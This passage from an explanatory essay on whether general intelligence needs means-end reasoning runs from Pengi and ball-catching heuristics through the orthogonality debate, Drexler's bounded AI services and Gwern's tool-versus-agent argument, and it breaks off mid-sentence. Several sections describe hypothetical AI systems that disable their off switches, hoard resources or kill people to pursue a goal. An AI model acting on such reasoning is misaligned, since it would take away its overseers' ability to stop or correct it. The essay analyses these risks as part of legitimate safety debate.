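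If the rules changed so that ice cubes no longer hurt bees, Pengi would go on lining up the cubes and kicking them, in effect out of habit. Agre similarly says that if the bees began to fly very differently, Pengi could not come up with the new ways of representing the game that it would need.

Pengi played the game slightly better than Agre, though less well than Chapman, who was an expert. Agre did not think its design was enough for all human activity. He expected that a harder game might sometimes require a plan, which Pengi would consult for advice as a person consults directions. Pengi also had the advantage of always seeing the whole board. Even so, he thought everyday life was "almost wholly routine" and less dangerous than the game, where enemies try to kill the player.

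Part of the reason is that people arrange their surroundings so that they have less to work out. Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* studies how the conventions that agents maintain simplify the computation their activities require. For example, if people in an office always return the scissors to the same drawer, nobody has to work out where to find them, although whoever chose the drawer may well have reasoned about means. In 1989 there was a dispute about whether a design like Pengi's could cope with much larger problems, and Chapman defended the design in *Penguins Can Make Cake*.

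### Good enough, and catching a ball

Real agents have limited time and knowledge, which is another reason to doubt that they do much planning. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the study of how people actually decide under such limits, when they can't list every option and its consequences. Gigerenzer (2021) argues in *Embodied Heuristics* that later economists wrongly took the term to mean finding the best choice after allowing for the cost of thinking, while many psychologists took it to mean that people are irrational. Simon held that explaining decisions requires studying both the mind and its environment, just as explaining how scissors cut requires examining both blades.

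Simon's best-known proposal is that people "satisfice", meaning they search only until they find an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above £300,000. If no such offer comes in two months, she lowers the figure, and if three come in the first week, she raises it. She never has to estimate the best offer she could get.

Satisficing makes means-end reasoning less demanding but does not replace it. The seller may still want the money to buy a boat. A planner can also satisfice, by stopping at the first plan that works. Simon helped design the General Problem Solver, an early program that compared its present state with its goal and looked for actions that would reduce the difference. When it could not yet take a useful action, it adopted the subgoal of making that action possible. So bounded rationality alone gives little support to the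 view that agents can do without subgoals.

Some shortcuts seem to remove the need for prediction, and the most famous is for catching a ball. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a catcher behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) replies that there is no evidence that brains do such calculations. When the ball is already high in the air, a player can use the "gaze heuristic". She fixes her gaze on the ball, starts running, and adjusts her speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant.

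The geometry is simple. Let *y* be the height of the ball above her eyes, *x* its horizontal distance from her, and α the angle at which she looks up. Then

tan α = *y*/*x*.

Suppose the ball is 20 metres up and 20 metres away, so that α is 45° and tan α is 1. If she keeps the angle at 45°, *x* must always equal *y*. When the ball has dropped to 10 metres, she will be 10 metres from the point beneath it. When *y* reaches zero, so does *x*, and the ball arrives in front of her face. She has not worked out where it would land, and she can ignore its spin and the wind.

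But a constant angle works badly early in the flight. While the ball is still rising, a player who keeps the angle from growing has to back away, even if the ball will land in front of her. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed six skilled fielders running forwards or backwards for balls from a machine about 45 metres away. The fielders let the angle increase, but ran at a speed that made its tangent grow at a steady rate.

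If the tangent grows by 0.5 each second, for example, the angle will be about 27° after one second, 45° after two and 56° after three. It keeps rising but never reaches 90°, which would mean the ball was going overhead, and it never falls to zero, which would mean the ball was landing short. A fielder running backwards only has to speed up when the tangent starts to grow faster and slow down when it starts to grow more slowly. A fielder running forwards does the opposite.

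The fielders did not behave as if they knew where the ball would land. Except on very short runs, they were still moving when they caught it. When a higher trajectory gave one fielder about a second more to cover a similar distance, he ran more slowly and arrived just in time, a needless risk if he knew where to go. McLeod and Dienes left open the possibility that fielders know where the ball will land but don't use that knowledge.

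Other researchers think that catchers do predict the ball's path, one of three theories described in Brown University's (2010) account of experiments on outfielders. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a catcher that plans. It predicts where the ball and its own body will go, chooses the best series of movements, makes the first one, and then plans again. When this catcher could watch the ball throughout, its path fitted the gaze rules about as closely as human paths do. So people may be planning even when their movements fit a gaze rule.

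The two accounts differ when the ball is going so far over the catcher's head that running backwards would be too slow. In this case, the simulated catcher turned away, sprinted towards where it predicted the ball would land, and looked round later. The best outfielders can do this too, but they can't be following a rule about the angle of gaze while they aren't looking at the ball.

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, tested the accounts against each other in virtual reality. They had people try to intercept a football under gravity 10% stronger or weaker than Earth's. If people assume normal gravity when predicting where a ball will land, these changes should bend their paths in particular ways. The 11 participants included in the analysis moved much as this model predicted, and not as rules based on vision alone would predict. However, the ball vanished for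 the last tenth of its flight and participants had to head for where they thought it would land, which may have encouraged them to predict.

The gaze heuristic probably explains only part of how people catch balls, and it applies only once a player is trying to catch the ball. In a match, she wants the catch because it will get the batter out, and she would let the ball drop if she heard that the game had been abandoned. Means-end reasoning can therefore explain why she is running even if a simple rule controls her legs.

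### Where the competence comes from

Animals provide cases that involve less reasoning. When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and rolls it back in. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen showed in 1938 that if someone takes the egg away after she has begun, she still finishes drawing her bill back towards the nest with nothing under it. Only the small sideways movements that would have steadied the egg stop when it is removed.

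Gigerenzer explains how a scout of one small ant species estimates the area of a crack in the rock when looking for a nest site. It walks around inside for up to two minutes, laying a scent trail, then leaves, comes back and walks around again, counting how often it crosses the old trail. Fewer crossings indicate a larger area, and halving the area makes the crossings 1.96 times as frequent. But if an experimenter wiped away the trail, an ant with only this rule would presumably take a tiny crack for a huge one.

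A possible objection is that such competence depends on means-end reasoning done beforehand. This is true of Pengi, whose designers worked out the trick with the two cubes, and it may be true of expert drivers who once thought about every gear change. It is true of the goose only figuratively. Geese that rolled their eggs back left more descendants than geese that didn't, and nobody had to represent a rolled egg as a means to anything. Much of machine learning works similarly, by adjusting a system according to how well its outputs score.

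Even where the objection is literally true, it places the reasoning in the designer or in the agent's past, so it does not show that the agent must reason when it acts. It does suggest that such competence will be limited to conditions like those that produced it. The goose, for example, retrieves its egg well under normal conditions, but continues the rolling movement if someone removes the egg partway through.

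Guan goes further in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?* and argues that good performance of this kind isn't intelligence at all. A student can solve a mathematics problem by blindly following the procedure she was taught, and a homeowner can make a lot of money from rising house prices without having foreseen anything. These examples are persuasive mainly because neither person would do well if things changed. The student would be stuck on an unfamiliar problem, and the homeowner has no idea what to buy next. The examples count against calling a narrow success intelligent, but it is less clear whether a procedure would lack intelligence if it kept succeeding on problems nobody had prepared it for.

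### Narrow systems, and a great many of them

Some of the most capable machines work without choosing means to an end. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, sometimes in minutes where laboratory work would take years. It runs its draft structure through the network several times to improve it, but these drafts are steps in a calculation rather than states of the world that the system tries to bring about. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, and on some standard tests the best ones make fewer mistakes than people.

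Great ability at a task does not require means-end reasoning, at least when the whole task is to give an answer. Someone who has to identify a bird in a blurred photograph can go and look for the bird, or ask a friend who knows about birds. A classifier just returns its best guess, yet it may still beat the person on every photograph in the test. But people usually want the answer as a means to something else. A chemist who wants a drug may look up a protein's shape to choose molecules to test, and she does all the reasoning that connects the shape to the drug.

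A large enough stock of these abilities might amount to general intelligence, but something would have to choose which to use and in what order. Eric Drexler has proposed building advanced AI largely as a collection of services, and a thousand excellent ones would certainly be useful. However, a thousand abilities can form a billion sequences of three, and no designer could check in advance which are worth using, so something has to pick one when a new problem arrives. If it picks the shape predictor because the shape will help it choose a molecule, it is reasoning about means, even though none of the thousand abilities does so.

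Alternatively, the selection could be one more trained response. This is somewhat plausible if, as Agre thinks, even novel situations are mostly made up of routine. The office worker has opened plenty of packages, though never this particular one. However, in a passage quoted on Chapman's website, Meaningness, Agre and Chapman hold that people do develop abstract reasoning, but late, because it emerges from concrete activity, and they ask how this could happen "even in principle". Until someone can answer that, it is unclear whether adding more responses would ever produce the ability to combine them in new ways, which Papineau's primate lacked even with only two responses to combine.

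## The view that intelligence must also judge ends

Means-end reasoning would let Papineau's primate work out that shaking the tree helps to repel a predator, but it would not help the primate ask whether its ends were worth pursuing or whether it should want something else. People sometimes ask these questions about their own lives, and some philosophers think that anything generally intelligent must be able to ask them.

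### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this idea against a well-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

- Premise 1: People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2: An agent could have any goal, however intelligent it is. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
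- Conclusion: A superintelligent AI might bring about human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence like ours, only much more of it. The claim that intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow. Adding that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't fix the argument, because the orthogonality thesis would then cover only part of the AI's mind, and the rest might still lead it to change its goals.

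The obvious repair is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, it is doubtful that an intellect far better than ours could have just any goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of her life. A far better intellect ought to be able to do the same.

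If "intelligence" instead means instrumental intelligence throughout, a chess program has plenty of it but has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, the program would have to infer that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it would win more often with more computing power. Müller and Cannon call this stepping out of a "frame", meaning the range of things that a problem makes relevant. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

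They then imagine a hugely improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if it is off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they never expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because a program that can widen its frame enough to consider its own off switch should also be able to consider whether Go is worth playing.

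The question is a good one, but the general illustrates it poorly. Her end throughout is to win the war, and she gives up the battle to serve that end, much as the office worker gives up on the scissors when the drawer is empty. Widening a frame to find better means is different from questioning the end, and an agent might be able to do one without the other.

### Thinking about a goal and keeping it

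The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as something beyond the instrumental kind. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goals, since by definition it could do any thinking that people can do. He leaves open how often it would do this, but thinks it would rarely change its goals as a result.

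An AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips might wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would need a standard to compare the two, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so after thinking it over, the AI would carry on making them.

Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the more powerful AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its own goal because this will result in more paperclips than refusing.

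As for the Go program, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A very intelligent agent could consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be *less* likely than a stupid one to accept it. Likewise, the program could consider the claim that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, other things being equal. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the program may well agree with the claim but not care.

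A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a LessWrong discussion prompted by Müller and Cannon's paper, tried to show what it would be like to have this indifference. Suppose you are trapped in a simulation with a Go board, and you know for certain that all real people will be tortured forever unless white wins. The other "people" in the simulation are unconscious. You would bribe, lie to and even kill them to help white win, and you would not think that anything mattered more than the game. None of this would require a defect in your intelligence. However, in this story you want white to win to save people from torture, which is an excellent reason. The example shows how an intelligent agent would behave if Go came before everything else, but not that an intelligent agent could value Go like this for its own sake.

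Another commenter offered AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, as an example of a superintelligence that never revises its goal. Müller and Cannon answered that AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all. The two sides disagree about whether this inability makes AIXI less than generally intelligent.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if an AI switched for this reason, its goal had always been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal like making paperclips.

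That assumption would fail, he says, if three controversial claims were all true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out. He also mentions an intermediate possibility, suggested to him by Stuart Armstrong, that reflection leads agents to one of several stable goals, depending on where they start. Müller and Cannon say they meant to avoid assuming that moral truths exist. But they need something to make reflection improve an agent's goals, and it is hard to see what this would be without some of these claims.

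Häggström's example also depends on the AI having exactly one end. Someone who wants a successful career, a happy family and a clear conscience can judge her career by how it affects her family, and may give it up without consulting any objective moral truth. The commenter who described the simulation thinks all ethical reasoning consists of weighing some of one's desires against others. If so, an agent with a single precise end would have almost nothing to reflect on, unlike an agent with many vague ends, though both could be superb at finding means.

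### Reasons for means and reasons for ends

The idea that reasoning about means can't stand alone is much older than computers. Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do if they want a certain end, from the categorical imperative, which applies whatever they want. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that nobody can consistently accept hypothetical imperatives while doubting the categorical kind, because people aren't required to take the means to their ends unless there are also ends they are required to have.

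Part of Korsgaard's case is against followers of David Hume, who hold that desires set our ends and that reason only works out how to satisfy them. A woman might say she wants to get fit but spend every evening on the sofa. If her end is whatever she wants most, and her actions show what she wants most, then her end was to lie on the sofa and she took the means to it. She can't violate the norm of taking the means to her ends, so the norm can't guide her. She has failed only if getting fit was still her end, in some sense, while she wasn't pursuing it. Korsgaard thinks this sense involves commitment, because someone who chooses an end accepts a kind of law for herself about what counts as a reason for her to act.

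This falls well short of showing that any ends are required, and Wallace (2001) describes the approach as "extremely ambitious". *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a working paper, defends the opposite reading of Kant, on which instrumental reason needs no such support. *Against All Reason?* questions whether there is a means-end norm at all. A genuine norm would have to be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow but that they can also break, and the paper finds no version that meets both conditions.

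Korsgaard's conclusion is about a norm. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that a machine without required ends would be bad at finding means. At most, it follows that the machine would break no requirement if it failed to take them.

Joseph Raz also denies that means-end rationality is a separate kind of rationality, but for different reasons. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) starts from the thought that a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to buy poison merely by deciding to kill someone. He argues that reasons to take means come from whatever makes the end worth achieving, and that they apply even to people who don't have that end. Raz imagines a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career. She still has a reason to feed her two-year-old, and therefore a reason to buy food.

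But people who ignore the means to their own ends seem irrational, even when the ends are worthless. Raz attributes this to faults in how they function as agents, and he argues that the same faults can affect their choice of ends. A teacher may believe that she ought to care about her teaching but be too weak-willed to start caring. Or she may care about it and believe that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but be too weak-willed to write them. Philosophers call only the second failure instrumental irrationality, but she falls short of the same standard in both cases. Chronic indecision can also stop people from settling on an end or from pursuing it. Raz concludes that people use one general capacity to recognise and respond to reasons, for both means and ends.

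Raz makes this claim only about creatures that can reason about their ends, so it supports Müller and Cannon less than it first appears to. If every agent had a single capacity for reasoning about both means and ends, a machine could hardly be brilliant about means and hopeless about ends. But Raz accepts that many animals can't reason about their ends, yet still have them, consider alternatives, and try again when they fail. He thinks that greater mental powers transform the simpler ones in humans, so that even eating becomes something we can deliberate about. A machine might instead resemble an animal that never questions its ends but is extraordinarily good at achieving them.

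Wright and Sparks (2023) argue in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that a machine that takes sophisticated and efficient means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent, even if people want it to pursue those ends. They are responding to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that machines should try to find out what people want instead of optimising a fixed objective. Wright and Sparks consider this an improvement, but they think a machine should also respond to reasons for and against the ends themselves, because people can want things that aren't good.

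This view has some merit, since we would call a person who devoted her life to counting sand foolish. But she might be able to solve any problem we gave her. She might even write an excellent essay on why counting sand is pointless and still keep counting. If general intelligence is the ability to do well across many kinds of task, she would have it. Wright and Sparks can use the word differently, but that doesn't change what she, or a machine like her, can do. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do enormous damage.

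### Doing mathematics mathematically

In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, Peli Grietzer argues that rational people take part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship and art, and act by the standards of those practices rather than directing their actions at final goals. He calls this "eudaimonic" rationality, after the ancient Greek word for a flourishing life, and sums it up as "promote x x-ingly". Someone devoted to honesty, for instance, promotes honesty honestly. With this account, he questions the idea that an agent first has ends and then looks for means.

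Grietzer's main example is mathematical research as Terence Tao describes it. Mathematics can be good in many ways, such as having elegant proofs or strong theorems, but Tao thinks the very best work also belongs to a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to new ones. Suppose a mathematician has proved a theorem by a long, ugly calculation. She could repeat it for a slightly different case and get a quick publication. Instead she looks for the idea that makes the calculation work, because she senses it is part of something bigger. If she finds it, she will have a better proof, and others can use the idea in their own proofs. The same work is both good mathematics and a way of promoting good mathematics, so Grietzer thinks it artificial to ask whether she values it as an end or as a means.

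This works only because the most excellent mathematics she could do is also, roughly, the mathematics that leads to the most excellent mathematics later. Grietzer admits that there are exceptions. If a billionaire promised to give $100 billion to mathematical research once the mathematician Jacob Lurie had done some long division by hand, the long division would greatly help mathematics without being great mathematics. There are many more ways to help mathematics without doing any, such as bribing a journal to publish a correct but unpopular proof. An agent that simply wanted as much good mathematics as possible would have to consider the bribe, but Grietzer's mathematician would not, because bribery isn't a way of doing mathematics.

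Qualities like honesty and kindness apply to everything a person does, so the boundaries of a subject can't rule anything out. For these, Grietzer suggests a rule that adds two scores. For an action *a*, it could be written as

*U*(*a*) = *f*(honesty of *a*) + *g*(expected honesty of the agent's later actions, given *a*).

Both *f* and *g* have a maximum, and the maximum of *g* is lower. Say that they are 10 and 3, and that a newspaper editor has three options:

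- She can print a completely frank report, which scores 9 + 1 = 10.
- She can leave out one awkward detail in return for records that will make her future reports more accurate, which scores 8 + 2.5 = 10.5.
- She can print a lie that will earn enough to run an honest newspaper for a century, which scores 0 + 3 = 3.

She leaves out the detail but won't print the lie, no matter how much honesty the money would pay for. She is still reasoning about means, since she gives up a little honesty now for what it will bring later. The rule only limits how much such reasoning can justify.

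### What would be left without means

Of these writers, Sylvan comes closest, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, to saying that people can do without instrumental reasoning altogether. Sylvan considers someone building a toy house out of blocks for fun, and argues that laying a block is already part of building the house, so it isn't a means to building it. Buying the blocks, which puts the builder in a position to start, is a precondition rather than a means. Sylvan thinks that people who do treat their own actions as mere means, as they may in a factory job done only for the wages, are alienated from what they are doing and not fully rational.

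The point about laying blocks is persuasive and fits Grietzer's mathematician well, but it doesn't show that the builder can do without instrumental reasoning. Philosophers often count parts and preconditions as means. Like the office worker who went for scissors, the builder who goes out for blocks represents a state she doesn't value for itself, having the blocks, and brings it about because she needs it for something else. She has to think of this step to build the house, even if we call it a precondition. Sylvan's argument is about what makes her intentions rational, so even if she accepts all of it, she still has to plan her trip to the shop.

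An agent that can judge ends still needs means-end reasoning. If Annabel finally saw that she ought to feed her child but couldn't work out that she had to buy food, the child would still go hungry. People often can't judge an end well without thinking about means. Whether it is sensible to take up the violin at fifty, for example, depends partly on how many years of practice it would take. If intelligence must also judge ends, then means-end reasoning is not enough for general intelligence, but that gives almost no support to the idea that an agent could manage without it.

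Grietzer accepts that practices need support from outside, because someone has to build offices for mathematicians and find money to pay them. He also asks where a practice stops. A human mathematician may still be doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, but it is less clear that she is when she takes the bus to work or buys amphetamines. An AI mathematician might open a programming console, search for new papers or harvest the Earth for computing power, all for the same proof. Grietzer doesn't think the standards of mathematics can reliably separate these cases, and he looks to virtues such as kindness and honesty to rule out harvesting the Earth.

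## The view that subgoals are needed but can be kept limited

People who take a middle position on subgoals think an effective agent has to acquire some resources along the way, as the fetching robot picks up scissors, but that designers can still stop it from gathering as much as it can. They think most hard tasks are like that of Grietzer's AI mathematician, which might need some extra computing power to prove its theorem but wouldn't need all of Earth's resources.

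### How much power a task needs

Erik Jenner defended this position in a comment on a post by tailcalled, who had written that people want AI to seek power and only need to learn how to direct it. Jenner agreed that an AI needs some power to do anything impressive. To build working nanotechnology, for example, it would have to run many experiments and simulations, which take materials and computers. He accepted that it could improve its chances further by turning the planet into computers, or by killing everyone so that nobody could interfere. But he argued that people don't need the extra chance of success, and that they want the AI to let them shut it down.

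Suppose that the fetching robot opens 95% of parcels by borrowing scissors when it needs them. Hoarding blades and batteries would raise this to 97%. Disabling its own power switch as well would raise it to 99%, because people sometimes switch the robot off halfway through a job. A robot that made success as likely as possible would do all of these things. One that aimed to open 95% of parcels could stop at borrowing scissors, although its designers would have to give it some reason not to go further. It would open four fewer parcels in a hundred than the first robot, and two of those would hardly matter because someone had chosen to switch the robot off.

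How much power an agent needs depends on how high a chance of success people insist on. If an agent had a 1% chance of developing nanotechnology with one data centre and a 90% chance with a thousand, most people who wanted nanotechnology would want the agent to have a thousand.

In reply, tailcalled doubted that "limiting power-seeking" was a useful way to think about designing a safe system, because it describes the solution only as the absence of something people often want. Designers would first have to work out which kinds of power-seeking they object to. An AI could also have a great deal of power and stay under human control, if it built up resources and infrastructure but never used them against the people it answers to.

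This last possibility is coherent, but it leaves less room for mistakes. If the designers of a very powerful AI are wrong about how restrained it is, people may have no other way to stop it. A flaw in the fetching robot might lose a few parcels. Jenner thinks researchers should try both approaches, because nobody knows how hard either will be.

Another commenter, leogao, expected attempts to avoid convergent subgoals to make AI useless, because what people want from it and what they fear come from the same kind of thinking. Leogao is probably right that the thinking is the same, since a planner that can work out that scissors would help can also work out that disabling a switch would help. But the planner doesn't have to act on everything it works out, just as Thorstad can see that money would be useful without robbing a bank.

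### The cake and the cocoa

In 2025 the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that subgoals have some built-in limits. They imagine someone who cares about nothing except baking one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, she doesn't care if the oven melts or the leftover eggs smash on the floor. But she has no cocoa powder, so she needs to get some.

She can't be nearly as careless about this errand. If she breaks the eggs as she rushes out, or the oven melts while she is at the shop, she will come home with cocoa but be unable to bake a cake. Her subgoal is to get cocoa without ruining anything else she needs.

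Instrumental subgoals are limited because, as Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains, the value of a means depends on the future it leads to. For example, cocoa is worthless to a baker if it never leads to a cake.

Wentworth and Lorell then put the baker in a restaurant and make the restaurant's long-term success her only end. She doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so she avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that any dish might need. She puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Clean plates and counter space are useful for almost every dish, and because she wants the whole restaurant to do well, this gives her a reason to share them. She leaves space for the other chefs and wipes down a counter when she has a moment. If this one cake were her end, she might instead grab as many plates and as much space as she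 could.

However, the limits protect only her own larger plan. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that she might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Raelifin, a commenter on their post, pointed out that the other chefs are working towards the same ends as she is, so one would expect them to cooperate anyway. In the original cake example, too, if the nearest cocoa belongs to a neighbour, the baker can steal it without damaging her own eggs, milk or oven.

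The limits can even make things worse for other people. The baker looks after the oven because her plan depends on it. If her sister wants to turn it off, the baker has the same reason to stop her as to keep the oven from melting. An agent that is careful with its own plan may also guard it against people who want to interrupt it.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest a way to extend the limits to strangers. They would like to build an AI with no final goals, whose highest goals would be instrumental, like the baker's goal of getting cocoa. It would avoid interfering with things that are useful for a very wide range of goals. Since people's plans rely on many of these things, the AI would mostly keep out of their way. Raelifin predicted that it would instead turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect agents with other goals. The answer in the discussion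 was that the AI would build such things only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and would make them easy for others to use.

This is a sketch of a research programme. It isn't yet clear what an AI with only instrumental goals would be trying to do. Protecting what is useful for most ends also wouldn't protect everything that matters to a particular creature. Another commenter gave the example of cockroaches, noting that the chef's good habits do little to keep the kitchen liveable for them.

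### Services that come to an end

Another way to limit subgoals is to give each system a limited job. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI services that together could provide general intelligence even if no single service had it. Each service would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superb translator would need to know about history, chemistry, sport and human motives, so its knowledge could be almost unlimited. But its task ends when it has translated the text. Acquiring money or more computers would only waste resources, and developers who train the system to be fast and cheap will tend to train out such behaviour. Drexler thinks this follows from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which allows even a superintelligent system to have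 no goal beyond translating one sentence.

A task with a narrow subject can still be open-ended. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that playing the best possible game of chess could require turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. To be a service in Drexler's sense, the task would also need limits on time and machinery. A program with two minutes and one computer to choose a move would gain nothing from a plan that took a year to produce results.

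To be general, the collection of services must also handle requests nobody has made before. Drexler proposes that some services would develop new ones. One might ask a client what she wants, another might design a system to do it, and others might test the system and monitor it in use. Some services would coordinate the rest. Drexler's proposal therefore still uses means-end reasoning, but divides it into many tasks, each with an end point.

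He applies this to the worry that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Medical research already consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments and deciding which projects to fund. Separate systems could do or assist with each one. People would still oversee the experiments and clinical trials, as law and ethics require, and could use other AI systems to look for problems in a proposed plan.

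Drexler doesn't expect competition to force people to give up the most important decisions. AI may have to take control where speed is vital, as in missile defence or financial trading. But long-term strategy usually leaves time to think, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options.

He does see dangers in his proposal. Services could interact in ways that unintentionally make the whole collection behave like an agent, and he finds "no bright line" between agents and non-agents. Convergent subgoals can also reappear at a higher level. A translation program need not try to survive, but people will maintain it as long as it is useful, and the company that sells it will certainly try to survive and make money.

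### Why passive tools lose

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that choose their own actions will outperform systems that only give information. He is mainly responding to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

Part of Gwern's argument is economic. If people account for a share *h* of the time that a job takes, then speeding up everything else can make the job at most

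1/*h*

times as fast. When a human overseer accounts for half the time it takes to make a trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. And as the program gets faster, the overseer takes up a larger share of what time is left, so there is more to gain from removing her.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

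Gwern also thinks acting makes a system more intelligent. A robot arm that moves at random will probably never grip anything, so a recording of its movements would teach a passive system very little about gripping. A system that controls the arm can try its best guess, see what happens and try something better. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself. In principle, an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to do nothing except answer questions. (It does have to learn when to do nothing.)

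This is a strong argument against relying on passive tools, but a weak one against limited agents. Gwern defines action broadly enough to include an image classifier choosing which part of a photograph to examine. A classifier that looks again at a blurred wing may identify more birds, but it isn't gathering resources. Similarly, the robot arm can get the practice it needs without owning the factory. Drexler's services also include agents, such as self-driving cars, as long as their tasks are limited. Gwern mentions Drexler's report only in a list of further reading, as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

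Gwern's point about doing nothing could be extended to limited agents. An agent that is free to take any step can always choose to stay within limits, so it should reach its goal at least as often as an agent that has to stay within them. Jenner had already granted that extra power would bring extra success, so his position depends on whether anyone will pay for that extra success. The owners of the fetching robot wouldn't pay much for a robot that resists being switched off, but a trading firm might pay a great deal for an agent whose slight ruthlessness makes it a little more money.

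### Agents in 2026

Gwern's forecast has held up well. By late 2026 AI agents are in wide use, often in teams. Engineers can have agents rewrite a huge program in another programming language, with one person supervising for days or weeks. The supervisor can't approve every step, because reading it all would take far longer than the agents need to write it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

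Drexler's forecast has been less accurate about the models themselves. He expected broad ability to come from many specialised systems, but a single general model can now translate, answer medical questions and write code. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that language models had significantly weakened his argument that combining such varied abilities in one system would be needlessly complicated. He still expected people to adapt general models to particular roles.

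Much of what has happened with AI agents fits this view. In a team of agents, one copy of a model may divide up the work while other copies write or test the parts assigned to them. If the job is to rewrite a program, it is finished when the new program passes its tests. These agents rely heavily on local subgoals, but nothing about the job requires them to keep gathering resources afterwards. This is good evidence that useful agents don't need open-ended tasks, but weaker evidence that the agents themselves are limited, since an agent might still take unwanted steps to complete an ordinary assignment.

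Other uses of AI don't fit Drexler's picture well. RAND, a research organisation, has modelled two extreme scenarios, one in which AI only assists people and one in which agents can do any task as well as people and can copy themselves. AI in 2026 is somewhere in between, and some of it is moving away from tasks with an end point. For example, a personal agent may have continuous access to a user's email and bank account, with instructions to look after the user's affairs. That job has no end point, and the agent could nearly always do it a little better with more money.

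## Whether a general agent can avoid planning

An agent with an open-ended job, like looking after someone's affairs, will often meet situations that nobody foresaw. It could plan in each one, or in principle it could look up its response in a gigantic table like Ned Block's. It is much less clear whether a real brain or computer could store enough ready-made responses.

### The fruitcake dispute

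In 1987 the AI researcher Marcel Schoppers proposed giving robots "universal plans", which would tell them what to do in every possible situation so that they never had to stop and plan. Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (*AI Magazine*, 1989) that there are far too many situations for this to work.

Suppose that a robot has *n* sensors, each of which reports yes or no, and that the robot only has to decide whether to act. The sensors can give 2^*n* different combinations of readings. A plan needs an answer for each combination, so there are

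2^(2^*n*)

possible plans. With three sensors there are 8 situations and 256 plans. With 20 sensors there are 1,048,576 situations, and the number of plans has more than 315,000 digits.

Ginsberg then counts the circuits that could hold these plans. He builds them from gates that each combine two signals into one. There are 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any sensor or any gate, so *g* gates can form at most

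16^*g* · (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1)

different circuits. There are far too few small circuits for all the plans, and most plans therefore need a circuit whose size grows roughly as 2^*n*. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

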